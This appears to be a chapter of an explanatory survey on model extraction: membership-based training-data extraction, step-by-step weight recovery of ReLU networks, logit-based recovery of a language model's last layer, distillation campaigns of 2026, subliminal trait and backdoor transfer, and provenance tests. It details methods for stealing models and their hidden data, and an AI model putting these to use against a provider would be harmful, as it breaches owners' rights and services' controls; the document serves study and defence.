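Membership tests were essential for sifting GPT-2's output, and researchers have since invented many more. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) tested whether the newer ones make extraction more accurate when the opening of a passage is already known. They took 1,000 passages that each appear once in the Pile, generated 20 continuations of each with GPT-Neo 1.3B, and ranked the 20 with each of eleven scores. When they ranked by plain likelihood, the top continuation was exactly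 right 50.8% of the time. The best score raised this to 51.0%. A score that compares the text with a lower-case copy, which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had used successfully on GPT-2, lowered it to 43.7%. The gains were just as small for models of other sizes, but accuracy was much higher for larger models, at 70.6% with 6 billion weights against 19.8% with 125 million.

This doesn't contradict the GPT-2 results, where changing the score raised the yield from 9 to 59 in 100. Those scores compared unrelated texts, some of which are easier to predict for reasons other than memorization. Twenty continuations of one opening are much more alike, and the memorized one is usually the most probable.

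The scores are more useful for judging whether the top-ranked continuation is correct. About half of these continuations were wrong, and an attacker has no original text to check them against. When Al Sahili and colleagues used the scores to separate right continuations from wrong ones, plain likelihood had an AUC of 0.826. The best score, which compares the probability of a continuation with and without the opening that precedes it, had an AUC of 0.879. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the wrong continuations, it accepted 40.9% of the right ones. In a batch of 1,000, that threshold would keep about 208 right continuations and 25 wrong ones, raising the share that are correct from 51% to 89% but discarding about 300 correct ones.

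These AUCs are far higher than the near-chance results of ordinary membership tests on pretrained models, but the task is easier. The wrong answers are the model's own incorrect outputs instead of genuine text from outside its training data, and the benchmark's designers had picked passages that were fairly easy to extract.

Al Sahili and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on company emails from the Enron archive and prompted them with the text leading up to a phone number. The models completed 33.5% and 44.8% of the numbers that had appeared once in the fine-tuning data, and 73.6% and 94.4% of those that had appeared five times. Plain likelihood distinguished right numbers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.91. The Enron emails have been public for years, so some of the numbers may already have been in the models' pretraining data, though that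 makes it harder to explain why the completion rates rose with repetition.

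## Can queries recover a network's weights?

Weight recovery, the stricter form of model extraction, targets the model itself instead of its training text. Queries can recover the weights of small networks of ReLU (rectified linear unit) neurons to many decimal places. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. A ReLU neuron outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. As long as no neuron switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, and its output follows a straight line as the input changes. When a neuron switches, the line bends. The position of the bend and the change in slope depend on that neuron's weights.

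### Reading one neuron

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ − 2) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 5)

The questioner can see f for any input but knows none of the numbers in the formula.

1. **Find a bend.** Hold x₂ at 0 and move x₁ from 0 to 3. Near 0, the output is −5 and falls by 1 per unit. Near 3, it is 4 and rises by 5 per unit. The two lines meet at x₁ = 1, where both predict −6. A query at (1, 0) returns −6, so the stretch has a single bend there. Any other answer would mean several bends, and the questioner would search shorter stretches.
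2. **Compare the slopes.** Measure the slope in each input direction just before and just after the bend.

| Point | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| (1.1, 0) | 5 | −13 |
| Change | 6 | −12 |

3. **Take the ratio.** The second neuron is on at both points, so it drops out of the change. What remains is the first neuron's weights, (2, −4), times its outgoing weight of 3. Dividing by the first entry gives (1, −2).
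4. **Solve for the bias.** The neuron's sum is zero at the bend, so 1 − 2·0 + b = 0 and b = −1.

The result, (1, −2, −1), is half the true (2, −4, −2). The missing factor of two doesn't matter, because doubling the outgoing weight makes up for it. But the sign does matter, and measurements around one bend can't determine it, because a neuron facing the other way, with weights (−1, 2) and bias 1, bends the output along the same line.

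To settle the sign, the questioner first finds the second neuron's line, x₁ + x₂ = −5, in the same way. Both sums are zero at (−3, −2), and moving along the second neuron's line changes only the first neuron's sum. The output is 0 at (−3, −2), 0 at (−4, −1) and 18 at (−2, −3). The first neuron is therefore on at (−2, −3), where x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 is +3, so the sign is the one already found and the outgoing weight is 18/3 = 6. The same test on the second neuron completes the copy:

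f(x₁, x₂) = 6·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 5)

Networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer, along with their connections, changes none of the network's answers. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) lists further changes that no query can detect, such as merging two identical neurons or deleting one whose output the next layer ignores. Recovering the weights therefore means finding one of a family of networks that all compute the same function.

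### Thirty years of reconstruction

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, credit Baum with the first algorithm, in 1991, which learned a network by choosing inputs and asking for their labels. Baum proved that it worked for networks of up to four neurons and gave preliminary evidence for up to 200. Choosing the inputs matters because, as Blum and Rivest showed in 1993, even deciding whether a network of three neurons fits a fixed list of inputs and answers is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. A year later Fefferman proved that the complete output of a network with smooth, S-shaped neurons determines its design and weights, apart from symmetries like those above. His proof requires infinitely many outputs and gives no practical way to find the weights.

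Practical attacks on ReLU networks came much later. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues applied essentially the procedure above to networks with one hidden layer that recognize handwritten digits. They copied a network with about 100,000 weights using 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed with the original on only 2 of 10,000 test images.

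The method did not carry over directly to deeper networks, because bends from every layer turn up along the same line and the questioner can't tell which layer caused which. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the problem like breaking a cipher, with the weights as the secret key, and took off one layer at a time:

1. Collect many bends and calculate weight ratios at each, as if all of them came from the first layer.
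2. Keep the answers that recur. Two bends from the same first-layer neuron give the same ratios, while a deeper neuron gives different ones at different places.
3. Use the recovered first layer to calculate what the second layer receives for any input, then treat the rest as a smaller network and repeat.

From the second layer on, the questioner no longer controls each neuron's inputs directly. For a typical input, about half the neurons in the previous layer output zero, which hides the weights attached to them, so the attack has to combine partial sets of weights from several bends. Rounding errors also grow with depth, so an error of one in a million in the first layer becomes one in ten thousand in the second, which can be enough to ruin the recovery of the third. To prevent this, Carlini and colleagues used the partly recovered network to predict where a neuron's bends should be, corrected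 those positions by querying the target, and solved for the weights again.

| Attack | Hidden layers | Weights | Queries | Largest error in any weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 100,480 | 1.2 million | 0.29 |
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | 1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 0.0000000014 |
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | 2 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 0.000000000001 |
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | 3 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 0.000000007 |

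In the first row, taken from the 2020 paper's comparison, the copy matches nearly every label even though some of its weights are badly wrong. Jagielski and colleagues traced such errors to roughly one slope measurement in 10,000 going wrong, which also makes the neuron's bias wrong. They repaired much of the damage by keeping the recovered weights and training the remaining parameters on the target's answers. In the worst case, this raised agreement from 80% to 99.75%.

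### Why the signs were hard

The sign test in the toy example needs an input that sets both neurons' sums to zero. Such an input is easy to find when a layer has no more neurons than inputs, but usually impossible to find deeper in a wide network, where each layer receives only zeros and positive numbers from the previous layer. There, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs, of which there are 1,024 for a layer of 10 neurons and about 10⁷⁷ for a layer of 256.

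Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with a statistical test they call the neuron wiggle. At one of the target neuron's bends, they shift the input slightly in the direction that changes that neuron's sum the most. In a layer of 256 neurons, each of the other sums changes by only about a sixteenth as much, and their combined change is about as large as the target neuron's own. If the shift turns the target neuron on, the total change passed to the next layer is about √2 ≈ 1.4 times as large as when the shift turns it off. Later layers distort this difference, so they take a vote over about 200 bends per neuron.

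On a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights, the method found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The experiment covered only the signs, so the 2020 method would have to supply everything else.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues say the whole attack takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with each extra neuron. But *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Foerster and colleagues in which the wiggle commonly got some signs wrong, and testing more bends didn't reliably help. Foerster and colleagues suggested guessing the difficult signs, which is practical only if there are few of them. Chen and colleagues add that recovering weights from slopes, the step before the signs, fails for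 networks whose layers widen sharply.

### Working from labels alone

All of these attacks need the network's raw numerical output, usually to 64-bit precision. A questioner who sees only the label can't measure a slope, but can still find the boundary where the label changes from "wren" to "robin". For a network with three inputs, this boundary is like a folded sheet of paper, flat except for creases where a neuron switches on or off. Each crease lies in the plane where that neuron's sum is zero. Two non-parallel creases from the same neuron determine the plane, and the direction perpendicular to it gives the neuron's weights up to scale and sign.

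*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first label-only attack of this kind. The paper reported recovering a network with 100,000 weights in several hours on one processor core. However, the method had to guess the signs, and according to Carlini and colleagues, the largest networks it had recovered had four hidden neurons. A network with few neurons can still have many weights, because each first-layer neuron has a weight for every pixel.

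Carlini and colleagues' label-only attack removes the guessing. From a crease, it walks along the boundary in both directions until it meets the next crease. Later neurons' sums change about 1.2 times as fast on the side where the target neuron is active, so the next crease tends to be closer there. The method again takes a vote, this time over many walks. If each walk is right 55% of the time, about 1,000 of them give 99% confidence.

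Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 weights that classified 52% of test images correctly. They took several shortcuts, assuming that all earlier layers had been recovered perfectly, calculating the boundary's tilt from the network's own weights instead of through queries, and leaving out the time needed to work out which creases belong to the same neuron. They estimated that a simple version of that sorting step would take weeks.

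Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, give a much higher estimate of the computing time. For the first layer of the same network design, with 100,000 creases, they estimate that the original sorting method would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years. Their own method takes 6.4 hours. They also ran the search, sorting and weight calculation using only labels, on a much smaller network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. They recovered the weights, up to sign, of the first two layers and of 26 neurons in the third. This took 21 million queries for the first layer, 1.8 billion for the second and 4.9 billion for the third.

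### Is it really polynomial?

The label-only attack needs at least two creases from every neuron, so it works only if every neuron switches reasonably often. Carlini and colleagues considered neurons that rarely switch unlikely in normally trained networks. Ito, Miura and Todo tested this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), using 20-layer classifiers trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. The probability that a layer's least active and most active neurons switched fell exponentially with depth.

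A neuron's share of the creases was proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is on for a random input. If a neuron is on for all but one input in a million, or off for all but one, its creases are 250,000 times rarer than those of a neuron that is on half the time. A neuron that is always off doesn't affect the attack, because it contributes nothing to later layers. One that is always on feeds into every later layer but leaves no crease, so the attack misses it and recovers the next layer incorrectly. Ito and colleagues show that a single such neuron can stop the attack.

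Canales-Martínez and colleagues searched their trained eight-layer networks for always-on neurons and found none. They also expected such neurons to be harmless when the raw output is visible, because the next layer's recovered weights would absorb their effect. The two findings are compatible if the problem appears only at greater depth. Ito and colleagues drew their inputs at random, so their result shows an exponential slowdown for this attack but not for all label-only attacks.

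They also propose a remedy, cross-layer extraction, which uses creases from the next layer to recover the combined effect of the always-on neurons. The resulting copy gives the same answers as the original unless one of those neurons switches off, which almost never happens. The dispute therefore matters less to someone who wants a working copy than to someone who wants every weight.

### Where the attacks stood in autumn 2026

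Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which each neuron sees only a small window of the picture and many neurons share the same weights. Chen, Tang and colleagues used labels alone to recover both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, an early digit-reading network. Recovering the roughly 2,550 weights took 2.1 billion queries and 12.7 hours. Weight sharing helps the attacker here because creases from different neurons all give information about the same few weights.

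Attacks on convolutional networks assumed that the attacker knew the network's design until Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed, in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, that the recovered weights reveal it. A neuron's weights are zero outside its window, which gives the window's size, and the spacing between neighbouring windows shows how far the network moves the window at each step. Liu and colleagues recovered the exact design of every network they tested, from raw outputs and from labels, with few additional queries.

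Limited precision has been another obstacle, since real services rarely compute with 64-bit numbers. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that all of a network's outputs bend at the same place. If the toy network had a second output, its slope change at (1, 0) would also be a multiple of (1, −2), so a classifier with ten outputs can give ten noisy readings of the same ratios without extra queries. Combining these readings made recovery more accurate, especially at 32-bit precision.

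Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, combined the two kinds of model extraction. They recovered as many neurons' weights as they could, kept them fixed, and trained the rest of the network on the target's labels. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the copies agreed with the target 56.4% and 58.3% of the time, better than copies trained on labels alone. These figures are modest given that the extraction stage had access to the target's gradients and true weights. When they withheld the true weights from the search for signs, the signs became less accurate, but agreement on small artificial networks stayed high. They therefore argue that agreement is not evidence of recovered weights. Labels also constrain the weights less than raw outputs do, because multiplying every final score by the same positive number changes no label.

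None of this comes close to a frontier language model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, gave five reasons:

- The attacks nudge an input by tiny amounts, but a language model takes tokens, and nobody can send it a word that is one-millionth of the way from "wren" to "robin".
- Language models mostly use smooth neurons, which leave no sharp bends.
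- They contain parts, such as attention, that the attacks can't handle.
- They are orders of magnitude larger than any network recovered so far.
- Their services return numbers of limited precision.

Researchers have since worked on some of these. Abad and colleagues addressed precision, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) cites papers on other types of neuron and on attention. But Llama 3.1 70B has about 58,000 times as many weights as the 1.2-million-weight classifier. Even at the 30 queries per weight that the one-layer digit network needed, recovering Llama's weights would take about 2 trillion queries, and deeper networks have needed far more per weight.

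### The last layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues avoided most of these obstacles by starting from the output end. A language model turns a prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and multiplies it by a matrix W with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The multiplication by W has no bends, so the questioner doesn't need to nudge the input.

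Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. Someone querying the model sees the logits for three prompts but not W or the hidden vectors.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| robin | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| nest | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
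| teapot | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The third column of logits is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would also give some combination of the first two columns. The number of independent columns, called the rank, is therefore 2, the same as the model's width (the length of its hidden vector). Real logits contain rounding errors, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sudden drop in the sizes of the independent components. On Pythia 1.4B, whose width is 2,048, the count stopped rising after 2,048 queries. Their estimate of the width was off by at most one on five of the six open models they tried, including a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model with a width of 8,192. On the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

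The columns also reveal W up to a symmetry, since the first two equal W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix made of the two hidden vectors. In every answer, the logit for "nest" is the sum of the logits for "wren" and "robin", whatever that matrix is. More queries can't determine W any further, because multiplying W by an invertible matrix and the hidden vectors by its inverse leaves the logits unchanged.

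Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. By varying the biases, the researchers could get log-probabilities for other tokens and reconstruct the full list. With OpenAI's approval, they recovered the whole last layer of two of its models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI confirmed that the method worked, and both OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the logits slightly so that their rank no longer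 gives the width.

The last layer contains a small share of a model's weights. In the 65-billion-weight LLaMA model, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that share is about 262 million weights, or 0.4%. The width is more informative because it tends to rise with a model's overall size, which companies often keep secret. An outsider with enough access to the logits could use the same count to check a developer's stated width.

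## What passes to a model trained on another's answers, and can the copying be detected?

An outsider can't yet recover a large language model's weights, but doesn't need them to copy its abilities. In functional copying, the outsider chooses inputs, collects the model's answers and trains another network to give similar ones. The copy can have a different design and entirely different weights. Engineers call the training step distillation, the original model the teacher and the copy the student.

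### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy's accuracy is how often it is right. Its fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. Suppose a target sorts 1,000 photographs into wrens and robins and gets 700 right. One person trains a copy on its answers, and the copy disagrees with it on 20 photographs. Another person trains a network on correct labels, and it gets 950 right. If the disagreements and the errors fall evenly across the photographs that the target got right and wrong, the figures are:

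| | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 70% | 100% |
| Network trained on the target's answers | 69% | 98% |
| Network trained on correct labels | 95% | 68% |

The last network classifies birds best but is a poor copy of the target. A company that wants a cheap product cares about accuracy and would rather not copy the target's mistakes. Someone who wants to study the target offline, for example to find photographs that fool it, needs fidelity, which includes reproducing those mistakes.

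### From equations to training

In 2016 Florian Tramèr and four co-authors, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models running on the prediction services of Amazon and BigML. Some were logistic regressions, where the probability p for an input with features x₁ to x_d satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

This has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen queries that return p are enough to solve for them. The copies matched the originals almost perfectly. Copying one Amazon model that read handwritten digits took 650 queries and just over a minute.

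Neural networks have too many unknowns for this, so copiers train a new model on the original's answers instead. In 2020 Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues, in *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, copied models built on BERT, a Google language model, using a few hundred dollars' worth of queries made of random strings of words. The copy judged about 90% of film-review sentences correctly, against 93% for the original, though the gap was wider for answering questions about a passage. The copiers started from a public model already trained on English text, so it only had to learn the task from the queries.

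People who copy a chatbot mostly ask it real questions, because they want its skill at coding or reasoning. The student model learns more from each answer if it is trained on the teacher's probabilities and not just its text. The text shows only that the teacher wrote "teapot" next, while probabilities of 0.6 for "teapot", 0.3 for "kettle" and 0.01 for "nest" also show which wrong answers were nearly right.

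### The campaigns of 2026

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The companies and agencies that complain about distillation accept that the technique is legitimate, but object to rivals using it without permission.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese developers generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most concerned coding, software tool use and multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that Claude could act as the judge in training another model. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and other infrastructure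 clues, and had checked the timing of MiniMax's activity against the company's public product plans, but it did not publish the underlying records.

The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes a campaign of over 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini and an OpenAI memo to Congress about DeepSeek. In an April memo, the White House accused China of a deliberate, industrial-scale distillation effort, the security association ASIS reported.

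In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and put the total distilled at billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also stated that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period and well after R1. Later versions of V3 could have been trained on their answers, but the original R1 could not.

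The Chinese government responded the next day. The Foreign Ministry urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral method that US companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The state-run Global Times, which published Chen and Li's article, objected that the advisory offered no evidence and cited an earlier ministry statement that many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

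OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* on 30 September. The campaign sought protected reasoning, the model's record of working through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. A student model can learn more from a worked solution than from the final answer. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the activity. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but the article included no reply when it was published.

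Most of this evidence concerns who asked the questions. Finding out whether a released model learned from the answers requires testing that model.

### What a copy inherits

A student model picks up what its teacher's answers show, such as style, methods and mistakes. Anthropic argues that its safeguards are unlikely to survive illicit distillation, but did not report testing this. A student can also acquire traits that its training text never mentions, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

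Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it as follows:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves wolves, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about wolves.
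4. Ask the student for its favourite animal, many times and in many wordings.

The best-known explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights, θ₀. Say the teacher's weights are θ₀ + δ, where the small change δ gave it the trait. Its outputs then differ from the starting model's by about Jδ, where J lists how much each output changes with each weight. If the student trains to shrink the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step at learning rate η is

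Δθ = η JᵀJδ

and the overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

δ · Δθ = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0

So the step never points away from the teacher's change, even if the inputs are lists of numbers. A student that starts from other weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the teacher got its trait from a prompt, with no change to its weights. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that a prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector.

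The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, the method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and varied its rank, which sets how many there are. For the model Qwen 2.5 7B, the trait passed best at middling ranks and vanished when they updated all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that opens a conversation. These are the shares of answers that mentioned wolves at rank 32, compared with 8.9% before training:

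| System prompt during training | Asked with the Qwen prompt | Asked with no prompt | Asked with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

A student model that names wolves almost every time under one prompt hardly ever names them under another, so testing with only one prompt can miss the trait.

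Researchers disagree about whether teacher and student must share their starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because only a student with the same internal structure can recover the teacher's bias from its numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on families of small open models whose developers had varied one ingredient at a time. They trained thousands of students on number lists and counted those that preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every control student did.

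| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in another order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The middle column would rarely exceed about 4% by chance, so the trait does pass between unrelated models, though usually weakly. The last column overstates the effect because it leaves out the students that gained little or nothing.

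Tang and colleagues also found that the frequencies of the numbers carry part of the signal. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the frequencies the teacher had used, which destroyed any pattern within a list. The Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the original effect, and the OLMo students 5–36%. They also got transfer in a 160-million-weight Pythia model while updating all its weights, which contradicts the claim that the effect occurs only with LoRA. Nief and colleagues' result may still hold for the larger models they used.

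If these results carry over to large models, a company's model will inherit little in this way when it is distilled from a rival's, but a model distilled from another with the same base could inherit much more. Repeated copying doesn't seem to strengthen the traits. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through successive generations of students and found that they mostly faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. Most of this work uses harmless preferences, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites experiments in which abilities and backdoors (behaviours set off by a secret trigger) also passed to the student.

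### Do two models share weights?

Comparing two models' answers does not reliably show whether one was copied from the other. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how far various models' predictions differed from those of Llama 2 7B. The predictions of Code Llama, which Meta made by fine-tuning Llama 2, differed more than those of two models that do not descend from Llama 2. Models trained on similar text resemble each other even when neither derives from the other, and fine-tuning can change a model's predictions a lot.

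Zhu and colleagues instead compare the weights. The numbering of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, because training starts from random values. Neuron 7 in one model has no reason to resemble neuron 7 in another unless both descend from the same ancestor. The test pairs each neuron in one model with a similar one in the other and checks whether the pairing preserves the numbering, using the rank correlation

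r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of neurons and d the difference in number within each pair. With five neurons, a pairing of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 gives r = 0.9, while a pairing with 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 gives −0.3. The evidence grows with the size of the layer:

t = r √((h − 2) / (1 − r²))

For r = 0.9, t is about 3.6 with five neurons and about 217 with the 11,008 neurons in a layer of Llama 2 7B.

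Among 21 models of that design, the test found all 69 related pairs out of 210. One of the models started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B.

Someone can hide a model's ancestry from this version by shuffling the model's neurons, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another version, which pairs the neurons twice, using two sets of weights that any shuffle must rearrange in the same way, and checks whether the pairings agree. It still recognized a relative after they had retrained individual layers from scratch, but it loses the mathematical guarantee on false alarms. Both versions need the weights of both models, and both treat a distilled model as independent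 by design, so they can prove that someone reused a model's weights but not that someone trained on its answers.

### Tracing a model through its answers

Before releasing a model, its owner can plant a fingerprint, for example by training the model to answer an odd phrase with a random string. The owner can then test a suspect model using only queries. If it gives the same string, it almost certainly inherited the fingerprint. This method requires altering the model and can't help with models already in circulation. A rival who distils the model probably won't copy the fingerprint, because ordinary questions never trigger it.

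Dataset inference, which Pratyush Maini, Mohammad Yaghini and Nicolas Papernot proposed in 2021, needs no planted mark. It is essentially a membership test on a whole collection, comparing the suspect model's performance on the owner's training examples with its performance on similar examples that the owner held out. It assumes that even a copy trained only on the target's answers keeps some of the target's extra certainty about the target's training data. On image classifiers, Maini and his co-authors could claim theft with over 99% confidence after revealing only 50 training examples. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that the method works only while the held-out set stays secret, because a copier who has it can train on it. An outside judge would therefore have to trust the owner about that data.

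Kuditipudi and colleagues looked for evidence that an owner could show openly, and found it in the order of the training data. A language model remembers recent text slightly better than earlier text. The owner therefore does the following:

1. Take a random sample of training passages and note when the model trained on each.
2. Get the suspect's log-probability for each passage, and subtract that of an unrelated model to allow for passages that are easy for any model.
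3. Calculate the rank correlation between the result and the training order.

Developers shuffle their data at random, so a model unconnected to this training run can match its order only by chance. That holds even if the suspect trained on the same documents in a different order, a case most membership tests would get wrong. The correlation is only between 0.001 and 0.1, but t grows with the square root of the number of passages. At a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 passages give a t of about 1, which is not significant, and a million give about 10.

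They tried this on 41 models that others had made by fine-tuning Pythia and OLMo, sometimes averaging several fine-tuned versions together. For all but six, the chance of an unrelated model showing such a strong correlation was at most one in 100 million. The three weakest results came from small models that escaped detection, but their fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text.

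The owner must have recorded the training order and must disclose at least part of it to convince anyone else. Many developers would rather not reveal what they trained on, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest releasing the order for a harmless portion, such as Wikipedia articles. The test needs many queries, from 100,000 tokens for Pythia to 5 million for OLMo in the main experiments. It can run on text alone by estimating the probabilities from the suspect's answers.

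Identifying a model from published text, without querying it, is harder still. Counting phrases that match different stretches of the training data took several hundred thousand tokens to give a clear result. A more sensitive method retrains the last part of the owner's model on reshuffled data and checks whether the text fits the original better than the retrained versions. On 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 models, it gave a typical false-alarm probability of about one in 700 from 640 tokens, but this probability varied enormously between samples. In experiments with much smaller models, the method stopped working after fine-tuning on about 1% as many documents as were used in the original training.

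### Did a model learn from another's answers?

The tests above look mainly for shared weights or shared training data, while the accusations of 2026 are about training on another model's answers. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, propose a direct test for this that uses reference models much as LiRA does. They train some students on a teacher's written reasoning and others only on the correct final answers, then measure how well each predicts the teacher's reasoning. A suspect that predicts it much better than the students trained only on final answers has probably learned from it. With a 7-billion-weight Qwen teacher and 3-billion-weight Llama students, the test detected every distilled model at a 2% false-positive rate.

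This result comes from one small teacher and one kind of student. The independent students also had not trained on any reasoning, whereas a real suspect may have trained on reasoning from its own developer's models or a third company's. An accused company would first question whether the test can tell such reasoning from the teacher's.

*Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) covers the narrower question of which problems a student was distilled on. Its method measures how far the probabilities that the student assigns to the tokens of its own answers fall below a high reference value. It beat earlier membership tests on distillation data but was weaker on pretraining data, and it identifies the problems but not the teacher.

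### Is the service running the model it advertises?

A customer may have the opposite worry, that a service is not running the model it claims to run. A provider can save money by storing weights at lower precision or by substituting a cheaper model. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed a way to detect such changes in *Model Equality Testing*. The customer sends the same prompts repeatedly to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had released.

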